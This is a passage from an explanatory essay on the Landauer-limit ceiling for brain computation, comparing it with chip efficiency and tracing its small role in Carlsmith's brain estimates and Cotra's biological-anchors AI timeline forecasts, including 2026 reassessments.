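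They also count operations a second way, based on spikes, and give a more conservative storage estimate. The table shows how these and other changes affect the ratio.

| Assumption | FLOP/s | Bits erased per FLOP | Landauer minimum | 3 W ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.24e18 | 128 | 2.37 W | 1.3 |
| Count only the difference between inputs and output | 6.24e18 | 64 | 1.18 W | 2.5 |
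| Their highest spike-based count | 1.72e18 | 128 | 0.65 W | 4.6 |
| Their lowest spike-based count | 8.6e16 | 128 | 0.033 W | 92 |
| Their conservative storage estimate | 6.9e15 | 128 | 0.0026 W | 1,150 |
| Highest spike-based count, but one spike per second | 8.6e14 | 128 | 0.00033 W | 9,200 |
| Erasures as in a digital multiplier (8 × 64²) | 6.24e18 | 32,768 | 607 W | 0.005 |

The highest spike-based count is based on every neuron firing 2,000 times a second. Sandberg calculates that an average of just over three spikes per second would use more energy than the brain consumes. In the last row, the brain would need 200 times its available power, so the operation count and this number of erasures can't both be right.

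Ma and Guo take the closeness of 2.37 to 3 watts as support for their model. Different choices within the model change the ratio by a factor of nearly a thousand, so the agreement is very weak evidence that the brain is near the limit. Even if their operation count were correct, it would be about 1/1,100 of the 7e21 ceiling.

### Comparison with chips

Current chips are also many orders of magnitude from the limit. Ma and Guo list El Capitan, which led the November 2024 ranking of supercomputers, at a peak of 2.7e18 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, or about 1.1e-11 joules per FLOP. A brain that used as much energy per FLOP would manage about 2e12 FLOP/s on its 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, it is about 500 times as efficient as El Capitan.

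Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how energy-efficient chips can become while still using CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. They add up the energy used to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy lost to leakage. They arrive at a maximum of about 4.7e15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

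| System and operation | Energy in kT |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit, one bit | 0.69 |
| Splitting one molecule of ATP | 25 |
| Ribosome adding one amino acid | 100 |
| Four-bit operation at the estimated CMOS limit | 5e4 |
| Brain, per FLOP, if it does the work of 1e15 FLOP/s | 5e6 |
| El Capitan, one 64-bit FLOP at peak speed | 2.6e9 |
| Intel Xeon 6745P processor, one FLOP | 1.6e10 |
| One cortical spike | 6e10 |

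The operations differ greatly in size, so the table can't rank these systems by overall efficiency. A spike, for example, affects thousands of synapses. The ribosome comes closest to the Landauer minimum for its own task, using roughly 30 times that much energy.

Chips use much of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. Levy and Calvert's figures suggest that the cortex also uses more energy for communication than for computation, but by a smaller factor.

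### Is the brain near a practical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bare Landauer limit is the wrong standard for a working computer. He thinks the brain is near the practical limits once the energy needed for reliable erasure, analog synapses and wiring is included. A reply on the forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes this.

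One argument that reliable erasure takes more energy than kT ln 2 is that heat constantly jostles a memory cell and can flip the stored bit if the energy barrier between 0 and 1 is low. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes one or two orders of magnitude more energy than kT ln 2. Present-day chips turn nearly all of this energy into heat whenever a transistor switches, but thermodynamics doesn't require that loss. In the bead experiment by Bérut and colleagues, slow erasure released only about kT ln 2 of heat even though the barrier was more than ten times as high, so the barrier's height doesn't set the minimum heat. But the erasures sometimes failed, and a fast, reliable computer might release more heat per erasure.

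If an analog signal consists of N particles arriving at random, its strength varies by about √N, so a precision of one part in 100 takes about 10,000 particles. An analog synapse that relies on random arrivals therefore can't be precise and also use extremely little energy. Sending a signal along a longer wire also takes more energy, because the wire holds more charge. Both energy requirements apply to a brain made of cells in salt water, but they depend on the materials and the design. Frank mentions superconducting circuits that carry signals with very little dissipation.

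Ho and colleagues' estimate gives a rough test of Cannell's conclusion because it accounts for reliability and wiring. A chip at their limit could perform about 9e16 four-bit operations per second on 20 watts. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, it falls short of this limit by a factor of about 90. If it does the equivalent of 1e17, the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, it is already at the limit. Cannell could therefore be right about conventional technology, depending on how many operations the brain performs, which nobody knows, but the reply has the stronger case about thermodynamic limits.

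The dispute matters for how much more efficient than the brain computers could become, but neither answer undermines the ceiling. On both accounts, useful operations in the brain use far more than 0.69 kT each, either because practical constraints require it, as Cannell argues, or because the brain is wasteful, according to the reply. 20 watts can therefore power far fewer than 7e21 of them per second. To exceed the ceiling, the brain would need a process like Frank's near-equilibrium chemistry, and that process would have to do work that takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s to reproduce.

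## What did the ceiling contribute to forecasts of AI timelines?

The ceiling made very high estimates of the brain's computation less credible, but it hardly affected forecasts of AI timelines, because forecasters worked from a central estimate millions of times lower. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. In an appendix, he considers the type of brain-like model that he thinks best fits the evidence behind the mechanistic method. His median estimate for running it is also about 1e15 FLOP/s, with about a 5% chance that it would take more than 1e21.

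The middle of these estimates comes from the mechanistic method. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and that each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs for each crossing, that comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The Landauer ceiling is 70,000 times the top of that range.

A limit so far above the estimates can only trim the upper tail of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1e15 FLOP/s and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. About 1% of the probability lies above the ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s, and cutting it off lowers the median to 9e14. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, which is slightly wider than Carlsmith's probabilities allow, the ceiling removes about 9% and lowers the median to 3e14,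 still a small change next to a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

Carlsmith accepts the ceiling partly because the other methods point to lower numbers, so that part of his confidence adds nothing for a forecaster who already uses those methods. He also defers to the experts he interviewed, some of whom were very confident in the ceiling, but he warns that his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

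### The estimates it challenges

One estimate near the ceiling comes from a model of a single neuron. In a 2020 paper that Carlsmith cites, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron. Running one such network for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, at 1e10 FLOP/s each, would take about 1e21 FLOP/s.

The basic ceiling of 7e21 doesn't rule this out, but the neuron's energy supply makes it look doubtful. If the brain's 20 watts are split equally among its neurons, each gets 2e-10 watts. At 1e10 FLOP/s, that leaves 2e-20 joules per FLOP, which is less than 5 kT. The neuron would have to do the work of about five FLOPs with each molecule of ATP. Christiano expects a single FLOP to take at least ten molecules. The network may use more computation than is needed to do what a neuron does. Carlsmith thinks this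 may be true of similar networks that imitate cells in the retina, and that they may use many more FLOP/s than the cells' job requires.

The ceiling is a better argument against the idea that matching the brain requires simulating its biology in great detail. A ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s divided among 1e11 neurons is 7e10 FLOP/s per neuron, and simulating individual molecules would take vastly more. If the ceiling holds, most of that detail isn't necessary for thinking, and some simpler program would perform the same tasks.

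Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that bounds of this kind are useful against claims that the brain must be simulated in great detail, and against the view that "we really just don't know" how much it computes. He compared them to using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes. Nobody would estimate fraud that way, but the bound would refute a claim of a trillion fraudulent votes.

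His own reasons for expecting a much lower number come from biology. He thinks most of the brain's computation is visible as information passing between synapses. Neurons are fairly similar across species, and he finds it implausible that animals with very few of them do large amounts of computing inside each one. Anyone who thinks human neurons do that much computing would have to explain when the ability evolved.

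### From brain FLOP/s to dates

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model. She explained to Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the term means AI that would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Her framework starts with the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s and raises it to 1e16 for the model. A transformative model might not need all of the brain's abilities, which would save about a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, as cameras are worse than eyes on several measures, and she thinks this costs about a factor of 100. She then divides by about 30 to get the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, which comes to 3e14. The compute for training follows from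 this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might get none for months. K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback training requires. Cotra estimates α at about 0.8, based on trends in existing systems.

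She is very unsure about H, so she divides it into three ranges, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. She also considers three other anchors. The table gives her median for each and her probability that it is the right guide. The last column illustrates what would happen if the brain's figure were 7e21 instead of 1e15.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Probability | Median with the brain at 7e21 FLOP/s |
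|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e27 | 5% | 7e33 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 2e43 |
| Genome (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 3e33 | 10% | 2e40 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 6e46 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 2e50 |
| All animal brains over evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 1e41 |

Cotra assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that training would take more compute than any anchor predicts. The neural network rows change the most because a higher brain figure raises both F and P, so training compute grows in proportion to the brain figure raised to the power 1.8. The evolution anchor doesn't change because she bases it on the computation of tiny worms, at 10,000 FLOP/s each.

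To get dates, she estimates how quickly better algorithms will reduce these requirements, and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets will increase the compute a developer can afford. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports her results as a 10% chance that enough compute is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra mainly took the 1e15 figure and the case for it from Carlsmith. As she described it to Filan, synapses fire about once a second, and each firing does the work of 1 to 10 FLOPs. Neurons are about a thousand times rarer than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much internal computation as a synapse does for neurons to dominate the total. Carlsmith had looked for places where the brain might do extra computation and found most of them implausible, and Cotra was generally happy to adopt his conclusions. She also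 took the firing rate of synapses, 0.1 to 2 times a second, from his report and used it as one guide to how often a model should use each parameter.

None of this uses the Landauer ceiling, and neither do Cotra's steps from brain FLOP/s to training compute. The ceiling could only affect the upper tail of her range for the brain, where it would make little difference to the dates. She assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century if training takes more than the evolution anchor predicts, about 1e41 FLOP. Even the short-horizon anchor reaches that amount once the brain's figure is about 4e20 FLOP/s, well below the ceiling of 7e21. Ruling out values above the ceiling therefore slightly lowers the probability that transformative AI won't arrive this century, and barely changes the chance that it arrives in the next decade or two.

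### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor shows how much depends on the brain's figure. Cotra supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. As an illustration, the two figures for the brain give:

- 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP
- 7e21 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 7e30 FLOP

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, which Cotra estimates used about 1e23 FLOP. The lower total is ten times that amount, and the higher total is 70 million times that amount.

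Cotra didn't expect 1e24 to be enough. Machine learning systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, for example, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations from birth. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, which gives the 1e27 in the table. She then raised it to about 1e28, reasoning that if much smaller training runs were sufficient, some company would already have done one.

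In the debate about the evolution anchor, Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle to convert energy into computation and set an upper bound on evolution's computation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* replaces his conversion with the efficiency of real brains and bodies. This lowers the bound by four to six orders of magnitude, to between 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. As with ATP, the observed efficiency of living things gives a much tighter bound than the physical minimum.

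### Does brain compute say anything about software?

Counting the brain's FLOP/s doesn't show when anyone will find software that matches the brain. Carlsmith gives a version of this objection for machine learning, where developers need enough hardware to train a system as well as to run it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

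He replies that training produces software that nobody knows how to write directly, so a forecast that includes the computation needed for training includes some of the difficulty of finding the software. Cotra made the same point to Filan about forecasts from the 1990s, which put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thinks those dates were too early because the forecasts left out the computation needed to search for the program.

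The reply works only if training on that scale produces the abilities in question, which Carlsmith does not assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's method partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judges that no such change has happened and progress has mostly come from more compute and more efficient use of it. He also credits Yudkowsky with the right conclusion about dates. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something faster first.

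Still, the forecast's largest error was about software. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the actual improvement at 200%, or a tripling. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match an older program halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower.

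Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute (compute adjusted for how well algorithms use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The medium-horizon anchor, at 3e34 FLOP, is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 1e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Closing that gap would take 21 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold.

Faster growth also makes the exact estimate of the brain's computation matter less. If Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 were too low by a factor of ten, the neural network anchors would rise by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. That would delay the date by a little over three years at the growth Cotra expected, and by less than two years at the growth Alexander reports.

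### Biological anchors in 2026

Few forecasters still defend the original dates. Alexander calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

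Alexander treats this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a remarkably good forecast. He adds that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Yudkowsky is much harsher. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argues that Open Philanthropy had bad timelines, with Cotra's median as his main example, and that these timelines shaped its funding at the expense of saner views.

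Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had defended a more modest use of the framework in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. But the lower growth rates in Cotra's model made its late dates poor limits too.

Forecasters now have direct measurements that didn't exist in 2020. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she uses time horizons to review her predictions from that January, and says her software engineering forecasts already feel much too conservative. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines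 in 2026?* presents seven exhibits, including AI revenue and METR's graph, and none is about the brain's computing power.

Some newer models still estimate a compute requirement. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be good enough at coding for a leading lab to prefer it to its human programmers. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's original model estimated how much effective compute this would take, but based the estimate on METR's time horizons rather than on the brain.
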